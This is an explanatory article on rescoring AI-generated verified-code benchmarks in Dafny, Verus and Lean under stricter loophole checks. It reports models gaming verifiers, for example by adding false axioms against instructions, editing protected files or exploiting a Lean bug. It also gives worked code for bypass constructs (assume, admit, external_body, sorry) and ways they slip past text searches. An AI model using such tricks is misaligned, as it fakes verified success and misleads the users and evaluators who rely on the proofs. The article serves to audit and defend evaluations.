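# Rescoring published success rates for AI-generated verified code under stricter loophole checks

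## What a published success rate counts

A program verifier is software that checks by mathematical proof whether a program does what a written description requires. Unlike testing, which runs the program on a limited set of inputs, a proof covers every input the description allows. Writing such proofs can take a skilled person many times longer than writing the program, so researchers now try to have large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write them. They measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and publish a success rate, which is the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted the model's submission.

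Acceptance means only that the verifier reported no errors on the submitted file. A file can pass without solving the task the benchmark's designers intended. How far a published rate falls when such files are excluded depends on what the rate counted.

### What a verifier checks

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method below adds up the first n odd numbers, and the total should be n squared. It is a variant of an example in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026).

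```
method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * k
  {
    total := total + 2 * k + 1;
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines form the method's specification, or contract. The `requires` line is a precondition, which means that any code calling the method must supply a non-negative n. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which means that `total` must equal n times n when the method finishes. The braces enclose the program itself and two `invariant` lines used only in the proof. Dafny's compiler leaves specifications and other proof material out of the finished program.

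A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first pass through a loop and after every pass. The verifier needs one because the number of passes depends on n, and no tool can step through every possible n. The verifier instead checks three things. Before the loop, `k` and `total` are both 0, so `total` equals k². If `total` equals k² at the start of a pass, adding 2k + 1 makes it (k + 1)², and `k` then goes up by one, so `total` equals k² again. When the loop stops, `k` equals n, so `total` equals n². Dafny also proves that the loop ends and that the program cannot crash, for instance by dividing by zero.

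The tool runs these checks automatically. According to a primer in *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), it turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove them. Dafny uses the solver Z3.

If somebody deletes the line `invariant total == k * k`, the method still computes the right answer, but Dafny rejects it because nothing connects the loop to the postcondition. Dafny can also accept a wrong program. Its tutorial gives the example of a method that should return the absolute value of a number, but whose postcondition only requires the result not to be negative. A body that always returns 0 meets that requirement, so Dafny accepts it.

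Verus applies much the same approach to Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. The programmer writes `requires` and `ensures` clauses in Rust's syntax, and Z3 again does most of the proving. Verus also has to check that results fit in machine integers, which have a limited size, unlike Dafny's ordinary integers. In Verus's guide, a function that multiplies an 8-bit number by eight passes only after the programmer restricts the input to between −16 and 15.

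Unlike Dafny and Verus, Lean is an interactive theorem prover, used by mathematicians as well as programmers. The program is a definition, and the claim about it is a separate theorem. The author proves the theorem with commands called tactics, which build a complete proof object. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that object, so a faulty tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. However, the author has to supply many steps that a solver would find unaided in those other tools. Lean's reference manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. The kernel checks only the proof. In its advice on how much checking readers should do, the manual also groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones.

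### Which parts the model writes

Verified code consists of a program, its specification, and proof material, which means invariants and assertions in Dafny and Verus or tactics in Lean. Benchmarks differ in which of these the model may write, and any part the model writes can contain a flaw that goes unnoticed.

| Kind of task | The task supplies | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation completion | Program and specification | The missing proof hints |
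| Vericoding | Specification | Program and proof |
| Generation from plain language | A description in ordinary words | Program, specification and proof |

Annotation completion is the narrowest of these. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) took 782 working Dafny programs, removed the assertions and invariants, and had models put them back. For `OddSum`, the model would receive everything except the two `invariant` lines. It has no legitimate reason to change anything else, but it could do so because it returns the whole program, so the benchmark needs a rule against other changes.

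*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) coined the name for the next kind of task, vericoding. Here the model would see `OddSum`'s first three lines and write everything between the braces. In the benchmark, the model fills marked blocks, and a script inserts them into a template that already holds the specification, which makes the specification hard to rewrite. But the model now chooses the program, so it can choose the easiest one that the specification permits. If the postcondition were `total >= 0`, the single statement `total := 0` would satisfy it.

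In the broadest kind of task, the model starts from a plain-language description. Deng and colleagues collected 154 tasks from a yearly verification competition and had the model write the contract, the code and the proof. A task counted as passed if the verification tool returned no errors, so the tool checked the model's code against a contract the model had written itself. (They also had each model assess whether its code matched the problem's intent, but reported this separately.) The end-to-end task in *VERINA*, a Lean benchmark (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also has the model write its own specification, but the final proof must show that the code meets the benchmark's specification, so a model gains nothing by writing a program and a contract that trivially agree.

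### What stands behind one percentage

A success rate is the fraction of tasks solved, so each task changes the rate more when there are fewer tasks. One task changes it by 1.3 percentage points in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which has 77 tasks, and by about half a point in VERINA, which has 189.

Some tasks need no model. Dafny verified 26.9% of the DafnyBench programs with every hint removed. The best model of 2024, Claude 3 Opus, passed 67.8%. If it passed all the programs that needed no hints, it solved about 56% of the rest.

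The number of attempts matters much more. Loughridge and colleagues gave each model up to ten tries at a file and returned Dafny's error messages after each failure. The best models passed about 54% of the files on the first try, and most of the later gain came within five tries. Breen and colleagues ran a much newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 782 programs and got 68.5% from a single attempt. That is almost exactly the 2024 figure, but the 2024 figure allowed up to ten attempts, so the two are not directly comparable. With up to 20 attempts, verifier feedback and a running memory of earlier failures, the same model reached 92.7%.

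Researchers use the term "repair" for letting a model submit an attempt, read the errors and revise. Repair also helps in Lean, where the best proof rate that Ye and colleagues found rose from 11.2% in one trial to 20.1% with 64 rounds of refinement. A model can also start again from scratch after using up its repair rounds. Zhao and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-120B one pass of 15 repair rounds in Dafny, and the verifier accepted a solution for 21% of the tasks. With ten such passes, the figure rose to 44%.

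A published success rate may also combine the results of several models. Bursuc and colleagues report headline rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. All three are model unions, which count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single model managed 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Each model had five attempts on most tasks, so the union could draw on up to 45 attempts per task. A union fairly measures what the available models can do between them, but it is a poor guide to what a user of one model should expect. Comparing a union with an earlier single-model rate also makes progress look steeper than it was. The same paper reports that success on DafnyBench rose from 68% for one model to 96% for a union in about a year. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%.

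All this makes it risky to compare success rates across benchmarks. The biggest difference is in the tasks. Zhao and colleagues liken such comparisons to giving one student an easy exam and another a hard one, since success may mean proving that a program stays within the bounds of an array or proving that it does everything its users need. Rates can also vary widely within one benchmark. The nine models Bursuc and colleagues tested together solved 95.9% of the Dafny tasks from one source and 48.4% of those from another, a set on arithmetic with very large numbers, although the models had ten attempts at the latter. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of sources.

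Zhao and colleagues contrast the earlier benchmark's rate of over 80% in Dafny with the 40.3% that Gemini 3 Flash scored on theirs, and conclude that a large number of elementary tasks had inflated the earlier figure. They may well be right about the tasks, but the earlier rate also covers nine models and five attempts and is based on verification, whereas theirs covers one model and 15 repair rounds and counts only solutions that also passed a check on the choice of algorithm. Nobody can tell from these two rates how much of the 42-point difference comes from easy tasks, let alone from loopholes. That would require two rates from the same submissions, or at least from the same tasks and model.

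### How an accepted file can fail to be a solution

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) object to the single verification number because it merges three separate properties: whether the verifier accepted the file, whether the proof refers to the specification at all, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) starts from the submission and finds two ways a verified program can be worthless: the question has changed, or the program asserts its answer without proving it. Together, these concerns give four loopholes.

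- A submission may contain a bypass construct, a language feature that makes the verifier take a fact or a function on trust; with `assume false` as the first statement in `OddSum`, any code after it would pass.
- It may contain a specification edit, a change to the supplied specification that makes the task easier, such as a new precondition that restricts `OddSum` to the case where n is 0.
- It may amount to a vacuous proof, which is valid but guarantees nothing, because the precondition is impossible or the postcondition is absent or always true.
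- It may satisfy a weak specification, one that has some content but still permits wrong results, as `total >= 0` would.

When a benchmark's own contract is weak, a model can meet it with a trivial program. Bursuc and colleagues describe such cases as valid tasks that differ from the intended ones. The model has done what the task required, but the published rate overstates how often it solved the problem readers have in mind.

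Most published rates already exclude successes that rely on some of these loopholes. Loughridge and colleagues counted a success only if the model kept every `requires` and `ensures` line and used neither `assume false` nor the attribute that switches verification off. Ye and colleagues marked a Lean proof as wrong if it contained `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues used a script to search every attempt for known bypass patterns, and sent any matches back to the model along with the verifier's errors. Breen and colleagues went further. They compared the original contracts with the final ones, searched the file for a longer list of bypass constructs, and had a second language model look for tricks that the search would miss. The pass rate in VerifyThisBench depends only on the verification tool's result.

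A stricter check therefore lowers a published success rate only by removing submissions that the earlier check accepted. Rejecting `assume false` a second time should not change the 68% from 2024, however many submissions tried it, because those submissions were never counted as successes. A small drop under a new check can mean that models seldom used the loophole or that the old check already caught it.

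## How to calculate an overstatement

Suppose that a benchmark has N tasks, that the verifier accepted a submission for A of them, and that F of those submissions also pass a stricter check. The raw rate is A/N and the filtered rate is F/N. Researchers express the difference in three ways:

- Points lost, (A − F)/N, is the fall in the success rate in percentage points.
- Share removed, (A − F)/A, is the fraction of accepted submissions that the stricter check rejects.
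- The ratio, A/F, is how many times larger the raw rate is than the filtered rate.

If N is 100, A is 60 and F is 45, the success rate falls by 15 points, the check removes 25% of the accepted submissions, and the raw rate is 1.33 times the filtered one. Because these figures all describe the same 15 files, a defender of the benchmark can report a 15-point drop and a critic can report that the headline rate was a third too high.

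The measures diverge most when the raw rate is low. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models annotate C programs so that a verifier could prove a given property, then excluded any output in which the model had altered the program or the property. The table shows two of their single-attempt results alongside the invented example.

| Case | Raw rate | Filtered rate | Points lost | Share removed | Ratio |
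|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 45% | 15 | 25% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, older programs | 37.0% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 37% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, newer programs | 3.6% | 0.3% | 3.3 | 93% | 14 |

Nearly all of Llama's successes disappeared, even though it lost the fewest points of the three. Readers can use points lost to correct a published rate, and the share removed to judge how far to distrust a file that the verifier has accepted. Xu and colleagues report an overall drop of approximately 20%, by which they mean the share of successes removed. The models that answered without a separate reasoning stage averaged 23.7% on the older programs before the check and 17.9% after it, so misreading the drop as 20 points would give them a rate of only 3.7%.

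Some of the N tasks may also be impossible. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, repaired 20 Lean mathematics problems whose original statements were unprovable. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the repaired versions and the other solved two. Impossible tasks that no submission passes increase N but not A or F, so they reduce the points lost and leave the share removed and the ratio unchanged. If evaluators publish N, A and F, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

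### Rescoring finished outputs or filtering during the run

The filtered rate also depends on when the check runs. Rescoring applies the check to finished outputs, so a model whose file fails cannot write another. Filtering in the loop checks every attempt and lets the model try again after a failure.

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the overstatement. Suppose each attempt at a task has probability p of producing an honest solution and probability c of producing a loophole that the verifier accepts, and otherwise fails. The run stops at the first acceptance or after k attempts.

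The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p − c)ᵏ, so the raw rate is 1 − (1 − p − c)ᵏ. When a run stops at an acceptance, the accepted file is loophole-free with probability p/(p + c), so the rescored rate is the raw rate times that probability. If the filter runs inside the loop, a loophole counts as a failed attempt, and the rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The next table uses p = 0.10 and c = 0.05.

| Attempts allowed | Raw rate | Rescored after the fact | Filtered in the loop |
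|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 80% | 54% | 65% |
| 32 | 99% | 66% | 97% |

With ten attempts, rescoring removes a third of the successes, while filtering in the loop lowers the rate by only 19%. The gap widens with more attempts. Even with unlimited attempts, the rescored rate cannot exceed two-thirds, because a third of all runs would end at a loophole.

Rescoring therefore understates what an honest run would achieve, whatever numbers are chosen. With an accurate filter in the loop, every run that ended in an honest solution would still have done so, and some that ended in a loophole would have gone on to succeed. It is harder to predict how many, because real attempts are not independent and a rejection message might steer a model towards an honest proof or towards a trick that the filter misses. On some tasks, the model may have no chance of finding an honest solution.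 If p is 0 and c is 0.05, ten attempts give a raw rate of 40%, but both filtered rates are zero.

The understatement occurs because the run stops at the first acceptance. Xu and colleagues instead drew 32 independent samples for every program and kept them all, so a sample without a loophole could still count after one that used a loophole. For models that reason at length before answering, the share removed on the older programs fell from 19% with one sample to 11% with five and 4% with 32, much as the simple model predicts. For models without this reasoning stage, the share removed on the newer, harder programs rose from 35% to 36% to 39%. This is probably because the models could not solve many of those programs without loopholes, so drawing more samples mostly produced more loopholes.

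It is also hard to measure how much a loophole check affects the success rate when the check runs during generation. *AutoVerus* (2024) describes a system that completes annotations in Verus and solved 137 of 150 tasks. At each step, a tool called Lynette compared the model's output with the original and discarded any candidate that changed the executable program, changed the contract, or used the bypass constructs `assume` or `admit`. It discarded 326 of 2,637 candidates, or 12.4%. This figure is not the share of successes removed, because Verus would have rejected some of those candidates anyway, and all 137 finished proofs had already passed Lynette.

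### Mistakes by the filter

Stricter checks can also reject good submissions and miss bad ones. Suppose a filter rejects R submissions. Its precision, q, is the fraction of those that are bad, and its recall, r, is the fraction of all bad submissions that it rejects. The filter has then rejected Rq bad submissions, and the total number of bad submissions is Rq/r.

In the invented example, the filter rejected 15 of 60 accepted submissions. If q is 0.8 and r is 0.6, 12 of those 15 were bad, so there are 12/0.6 = 20 bad submissions in all, and the genuine success rate is 40% rather than 45%. If q is 0.5 and r is 0.9, there are about eight bad submissions, and the genuine rate is about 52%. When q and r are equal, the good submissions the filter rejected and the bad ones it passed cancel out in the total.

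Evaluators increasingly use language models as filters, but the models' precision varies widely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models whether Lean statements matched the problems they were meant to express. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors in a set with known answers, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a precision of 89% and a recall of 86% on the narrower task of deciding which warnings from an automatic checker were real. If a filter rejected 15 submissions, the estimated number of bad submissions, including any the filter missed, would be about four at GPT-5.2's error rates and between 15 and 16 at Gemini's. Both models were judging benchmark statements rather than submitted solutions, so these numbers only illustrate the range.

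Precision also depends on what share of the files are bad. Suppose a filter catches 90% of bad files and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. If half of all files are bad, about 95% of its rejections are correct, but if only 2% are bad, about 27% are correct. An auditor therefore cannot reuse a value of q from another benchmark, and has to estimate it by reading a random sample of the rejected files. Estimating r takes more work, because the bad files that the filter missed are mixed in with the good files it passed.

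Some checks are much too strict. In CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks, a model writes a specification from a plain-language description and must prove it equivalent to a reference written by a person. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmark, and the check accepted 59 specifications. Claude's own analysis of the failures put the number of valid specifications at 147. It attributed 66 rejections to faults in the reference and 22 others to different but defensible readings of the description. If that analysis is correct, at most 14 of the 102 rejections were justified, which makes q about 0.14. This estimate calls for some caution because Claude was judging its own work, but the researchers inspected its output, and CLEVER's creators accepted the full audit's finding of errors in 80 references.

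Simple structural checks can also reject good work. Vempaty and colleagues require a Dafny postcondition to mention a function or predicate from a separate specification file, and they point out that a meaningful postcondition can fail this check. Xu and colleagues reject any change to the program, including one case where a model turned a global variable into a macro without affecting the result or the property.

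An audit can find no bad files even when some exist. If a fraction x of the files is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen files are all good is (1 − x)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when x is roughly 3/n, so if none of n sampled files is bad, the upper 95% bound on the true share is about 3/n (the rule of three). Thirty clean files give a bound of about 10%, and an auditor needs about 300 to lower it to 1%.

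Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and data source, and found no cheating beyond what their script had already caught. The 3/n shortcut is too crude for samples this small. The exact 95% upper bound is 45%, so the result for any one combination is compatible with cheating in almost half of its successes. Pooling ten clean groups of five would lower the bound to about 6%, but only for an average that weights each group equally, however many successes it was drawn from. These bounds also assume that the reader recognises every bad file. If the reader notices only a fraction r of them, the bound for a sample of n files rises to about 3/(nr).

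### Changes in the verifier

A success rate can also fall because the verifier has changed. Verus is developing quickly, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *EXVERUS* by rerunning AutoVerus on its own benchmark. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus solved 75.33% of the tasks under the August 2024 version of Verus and 52.7% under the July 2025 version. This drop of 22.6 percentage points, or 30% of the successes, is larger than the one the loophole check caused in the invented example.

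The two reasons they give are that AutoVerus's prompts contain repair advice written for the older version's error messages, and that the newer version rejects some proofs the older one accepted. Only the second would matter to somebody rescoring stored proofs, because the first only worsens the proofs the system produces in a new run.

Even with the original version, the rerun fell short of the published result. *AutoVerus* reports a success rate of 81.3% (122 of 150 tasks) on the first attempt, and its headline figure of 91.3% allows three attempts. Anyone who compared that headline figure with the rerun's 52.7% would conclude that it was 1.7 times as high as it should be, without having found any loopholes. Yang and colleagues' main comparison gives an even lower figure, 39.0%, for the same system and model on the newer version. That comparison leaves out four tasks that no longer verify,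 but four tasks are too few to explain a gap of almost 14 points, so something else about the runs probably differed.

*KVerus* (2026) shows a similar decline with another model, Claude Sonnet 4.0. AutoVerus solved 129 of the 150 tasks on the March 2025 release of Verus, 90 on the June release and 87 on the August release, which began to require an explicit argument that loops terminate. Across three benchmarks with 313 tasks, its successes fell from 234 to 178. *KVerus* reports this as a drop of 23.9%, which is again a share of the original successes; the success rate fell by 17.9 percentage points. The KVerus system, which looks up documentation for the release in use, solved 254 tasks on the March release and 251 on the August one, though it dipped to 217 in between. Outdated advice therefore probably explains much of AutoVerus's decline.

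An auditor can separate the effect of the stricter check from the effect of a newer verifier version by running the stored files through the original version, with and without the check. If the original version no longer runs, the auditor should first count how many files the new version rejects without the stricter check. Some of those rejections may be correct, because updates also fix bugs that caused the verifier to accept false proofs.

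### Direct rescoring studies

Nobody appears to have published a direct rescoring of a major benchmark for verified code in Dafny, Verus or Lean. Such a study would apply a stricter check to the stored submissions behind a published rate and report how many still pass.

The closest case in Lean concerns mathematics. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reported that the larger of its two models solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, and that the smaller one solved 13 others, for a total of 62. In a May 2025 post on the Lean community's forum, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) called on the developers to recheck all their proofs. Lean users had found at least three that exploited a bug, one in another benchmark and two among the smaller model's PutnamBench solutions.

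The exploit used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful lemma and leaves a `sorry` in the proof. Lean normally warns about a `sorry`, but in the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, combining the command with a particular change of type level suppressed the warning, and Lean never passed the theorem to its kernel. The evaluation software detected no error and counted the proof as a success.

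Rute proposed several checks, partly because no single one is enough. Listing the axioms each theorem depends on would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. A separate tool that rechecks finished theorems with the kernel would have missed it, because there was no finished theorem to recheck. Rute also recommended comparing each proof with the original problem statement. George Tsoukalas, who verifies PutnamBench results, replied that he had received the proofs and would need time to review them.

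*Goedel-Prover-V2* later credited the larger DeepSeek model with 47 problems rather than 49. The two faulty proofs don't explain this difference, because they came from the smaller model. If both were among the smaller model's 13 additional solutions, removing them lowers the total from 62 to 60, a 3% reduction. The true reduction could be larger, because *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* notes that the smaller model often used a pair of functions for the sizes of finite sets, and Rute identified one of them as a way to trigger the bug. Removing all 13 solutions would lower the total by 21%.

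Researchers have done the full calculation for ordinary software, where tests decide whether a program is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 study of one agent's successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The study found that 32.67% of these successes involved a leaked solution and 31.08% had passed weak tests. Excluding these cases lowered the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%, so the check removed 68% of the successes. The 2026 work also recommends that anyone who strengthens a benchmark publish how many earlier successes still pass.

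For verified code, the nearest substitutes are paired rates from newer benchmarks, such as AlgoVeri's, and reruns of earlier systems. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier Dafny pipeline around Claude Opus 4.7 and applied their check to the new outputs. Such a rerun measures the share of successes the check removes from the new outputs, but the original model may have used loopholes more or less often.

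## Assumed facts and trusted functions

Dafny, Verus and Lean all let a programmer declare something true without proving it. Programmers need this to postpone part of a long proof or to call unverified code. In a benchmark, the same constructs would let a model pass almost any task. How much they inflate a success rate depends on how often models use them and how many of those uses the evaluators catch.

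### What each construct does

This version of `OddSum` has no loop and always returns 0, but Dafny accepts it.

```
method OddSum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * n
{
  total := 0;
  assume {:axiom} total == n * n;
}
```

An `assume` statement makes the verifier ignore every run in which the stated fact is false. Here `total` is 0, so the verifier checks only runs where n is 0, and the postcondition holds for those. A call with n = 5 still returns 0. The `{:axiom}` attribute only suppresses a warning.

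Dafny's reference manual also covers three attributes that apply to a whole declaration. `{:axiom}` on a lemma or method makes Dafny assume the postcondition, even if the body is missing. `{:extern}` marks the body as written in another language, so other code can rely on a contract that Dafny has not checked. `{:verify false}` turns off all checks on a method.

Verus has an `assume` that works in the same way, and an `admit()` that accepts whatever is left to prove at that point. The attribute `external_body` covers a whole function:

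```
#[verifier::external_body]
fn triple(x: u8) -> (result: u16)
    ensures result == 3 * x
{
    0
}
```

Verus processes the `ensures` line but skips the body, so it assumes that any call to `triple` returns three times the input, even though the function returns 0. The attribute can do more damage on a lemma. If the lemma's postcondition is `false`, Verus can prove anything in code that calls it, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Verus also accepts a lemma without a proof if it is marked with the keyword `axiom`.

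In Lean, a model can add an axiom that states the result it was supposed to prove:

```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := 0

axiom double_spec : ∀ n, double n = n + n

theorem double_correct (n : Nat) : double n = n + n :=
  double_spec n
```

The kernel accepts the theorem because it follows from the axiom, even though the axiom is false. The placeholder `sorry` has the same effect because Lean turns it into an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to Lean's manual.

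Proofs that trust compiled code are harder to spot. Some proofs consist of a calculation, which Lean's kernel normally carries out. The tactic `decide +native` instead runs the calculation as compiled code, which is faster, and accepts the answer through an axiom. But a programmer can use the attribute `implemented_by` to make the compiled code run a different function from the one the theorem is about. If the two functions return different results, Lean can accept a false theorem.

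### Legitimate uses

Many legitimate files contain these constructs. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* presents `external_body` as a way to connect a verified component to the rest of a system. Verus' *assume_specification* describes a directive that attaches a trusted contract to a function from an outside library. Lean's logic includes three standard axioms that much ordinary mathematics depends on.

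Benchmark tasks can contain trusted functions too. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) has 849 tasks taken from eight verified Rust systems, including operating systems and storage software. Each file has one function to prove, and annotations make Verus assume the contracts of all the others without proof. A filter that rejected every file with a trusted function would therefore reject every correct solution that relied on such a function.

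Proofs of larger projects can also rely on existing assumptions. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a new proof of Curve25519-dalek, a library used by the messaging app Signal. The finished proof relied on 48 axioms, all of which were in the trusted library before the model started. Both this proof and the human-written one call an existing helper lemma whose body is `assume(false)`.

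Evaluators therefore need to check for assumptions and trusted functions that the submission has added to the task. These additions may be an honest record of unfinished work. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to specify and verify a doubly linked list in Verus, and openly tracked the number of `assume` statements as it fell from 75 to 11. The final output was "45 verified, 0 errors", with the 11 assumptions still in place. All 11 concerned the link between the chain of nodes in memory and the abstract list it represents, which Claude could not prove. A benchmark that relied only on the verifier's summary would have counted this as a complete success.

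### Searching the text

The simplest check is to search the submission for suspicious words. According to Verus' guide to using language models, searching the added text for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `axiom` easily finds most such shortcuts, but precisely checking for changes to the program or the contract requires a parser.

A plain word search also rejects some correct proofs. The guide includes a correct proof by Claude Sonnet 4.5 whose comments mention two library facts, `axiom_seq_push_index_different` and `axiom_seq_push_index_same`. A search for `axiom` would reject this proof, even though the guide notes that an empty proof would also have worked. Ignoring comments would prevent some of these mistakes, but a proof may also legitimately call a library lemma with `axiom` in its name.

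A narrower search pattern misses more tricks. A search for `admit(` finds the usual call, but misses it if the model imports `admit` as `shh` and then writes `shh()`. In Lean, `sorry` may not appear in the written proof at all. *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?* (Hanson, 2026) shows a theorem whose written proof is just `rfl`, which normally means that both sides are equal by definition, but Lean had replaced the proof with `sorry`. The `apply?` bug behind the faulty DeepSeek proofs hid a `sorry` in a similar way.

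Dafny offers an alternative to searching for `assume`. According to an older manual page on linuxmanpag.es, the option `/noCheating:1` makes the verifier treat every assumption as an assertion that it must prove. The false `OddSum` above would fail, but an `assume` that Dafny can prove would pass. The page does not describe similar treatment of `{:extern}` or `{:verify false}`, so an evaluator would still need another check for those.

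### Comparing syntax trees

A parser turns a file into a syntax tree, which labels each part of the code as a contract, a function call, a comment and so on. An evaluator can compare the submission's tree with the original task's and reject only what the model added or changed.

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros et al., 2026) applies this approach to a new set of Verus tasks. The tasks are translated from TLA+, a language engineers use to model distributed systems such as databases. Language models have to prove properties of these systems, such as "no two nodes are leaders at once". Each proof must pass the verifier and two additional checks.

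The first uses Lynette, the comparison tool from AutoVerus. It requires function signatures, contracts, executable code and the definitions used in specifications to match those in the task exactly. The model may add lemmas and definitions but may not delete anything. Strelbytska and colleagues note that the comparison deliberately ignores proof bodies, so that a model can prove a lemma in any way. An `admit()` inside a proof would therefore pass.

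Their second check covers that gap by rejecting any trust marker that appears in the submission but not in the task, ignoring comments. Their examples include:

- `admit()`, including calls under another name;
- `assume(false)`, including one hidden inside a macro, a piece of code that expands into other code;
- an `external_body` lemma whose postcondition is `false`;
- an `axiom` lemma whose postcondition is `false`.

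The check compares the submission with the task, so it accepts trusted functions that the task supplied but cannot detect a false assumption already in the task. It also depends on a complete list of markers, which may need updating as Verus adds features.

The check can also reject the only possible solution. Yang and colleagues made a harder version of 460 VeruSAGE tasks by removing helper lemmas. Some of those lemmas contained axioms that a task needed and that nobody could prove from the rest of the file. The researchers tried to keep all such lemmas, but acknowledge that they may have removed some by mistake. A model could then finish the task only by adding an axiom, which a check for new trust markers would reject.

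Counting markers is a cruder form of comparison. One of Sun and colleagues' checks requires that the number of `assume` calls and `external_body` attributes not increase, so by itself it would miss a model replacing a harmless assumption with a harmful one. Another check looks for new names starting with `axiom_`, so it would miss a change to the statement of an existing axiom. The researchers covered that case by freezing the files that held the axioms.

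### Listing the axioms behind a proof

Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems in its proof. For the example above, the command `#print axioms double_correct` would report `double_spec`. Lean's manual recommends checking that the list contains only the three standard axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` appears, the theorem or something it depends on is unfinished.

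This catches much that a text search misses, because it works on the finished proof rather than the text the model wrote. In Hanson's example, the list included `sorryAx` although the written proof was just `rfl`. The check also ignores an axiom that a file declares but the theorem never uses.

An evaluator who permits only the standard axioms will reject some good proofs. Rute (2025) points out that some problems in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, themselves use axioms. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-size binary numbers, also adds an axiom because it uses compiled evaluation. According to Lean's manual, such uses are generally trustworthy.

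An evaluator who instead bans particular names has to keep the list up to date. Compiled evaluation used to appear as `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since Lean 4.29, tactics that use compiled evaluation have created a separate axiom for each calculation, with `_native` in its name, and version 4.35 removed the old mechanism. A filter that looks only for the old name would now let these proofs through.

The list also doesn't show whether the model proved the right theorem, and Rute warns that the command that prints it is user-interface code and may have bugs. For unreviewed AI-generated proofs, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The evaluator first writes a trusted file containing the theorem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Comparator then checks that the submission's statements, and every definition they use, exactly match those in the trusted file. It also checks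 that several independently written kernels accept the proofs and that the proofs use only permitted axioms. The evaluator can add a task's own axioms to the permitted list. Comparator will still accept a proof of the wrong theorem if that is the theorem stated in the trusted file.

### How often models use them

The Verus guide says that models cheat a lot on difficult proofs, but gives no figures. The published counts come from quite different settings, and few of them count bypass constructs separately from other violations.

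The clearest case comes from an early version of the cryptographic project. Sun and colleagues replaced the library's proofs with 1,178 `admit()` placeholders and had a model fill them in over 451 rounds. The prompt prohibited new axioms, but no program enforced the rule. The model reported success on 97.1% of the proof obligations. A manual audit then found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the model had added, and another five broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

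If the 97.1% refers to those 1,178 placeholders, removing the 11 proofs lowers the rate to 96.2%, and removing all 16 lowers it to 95.7%. The invented axioms could still have been dangerous for anyone relying on the library, because ten of the 11 were false. One had no precondition and made any string of bytes count as the correct compressed form of any point on the curve.

In a fresh session, the model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements it had assumed, for $45. Rescoring would have counted the assumed statements as failures, while a check during the run might have led the model to find these proofs. The researchers trace the invented axioms to long sessions in which the model kept rereading its own growing record. They also note that the model never broke the one rule that a program enforced, a ban on changing the specification.

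The researchers then expanded the automatic checks to a set of eight and split the main task into 27 targets. All 27 accepted targets passed again in a fresh environment, with no false successes and no retractions. In early setups that never finished the task, the checks had caught one weakened specification and one edit to the verifier. No such events appear in the records of the later, successful runs. During work on the 27 targets, the checks also rejected an apparently complete proof after the model had edited a file it was supposed to leave alone, and the model produced an acceptable version in the next round. This is a good record, but the researchers tuned the checks on this one library and acknowledge that the checks cannot rule out unforeseen tricks.

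*TLA-Verus* provides counts for more models. Strelbytska and colleagues tested 11 models on 40 of their own tasks, in two translations, and on the 150 AutoVerus tasks. Each model got three samples per task, with up to ten verifier runs per sample. They classified the failed samples from tasks that a given model never solved. On the AutoVerus tasks, 5% of these 1,065 samples had passed the verifier but failed the checks. On their own tasks, about five of 924 samples had done so.

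They label this category as edits to the program or specification and have no separate category for bypass constructs, so it probably includes any that the checks caught in these samples. The figure for their own tasks is low partly because the model returned only the body of one proof and a script inserted it into the original file, which left the model little chance to change anything else.

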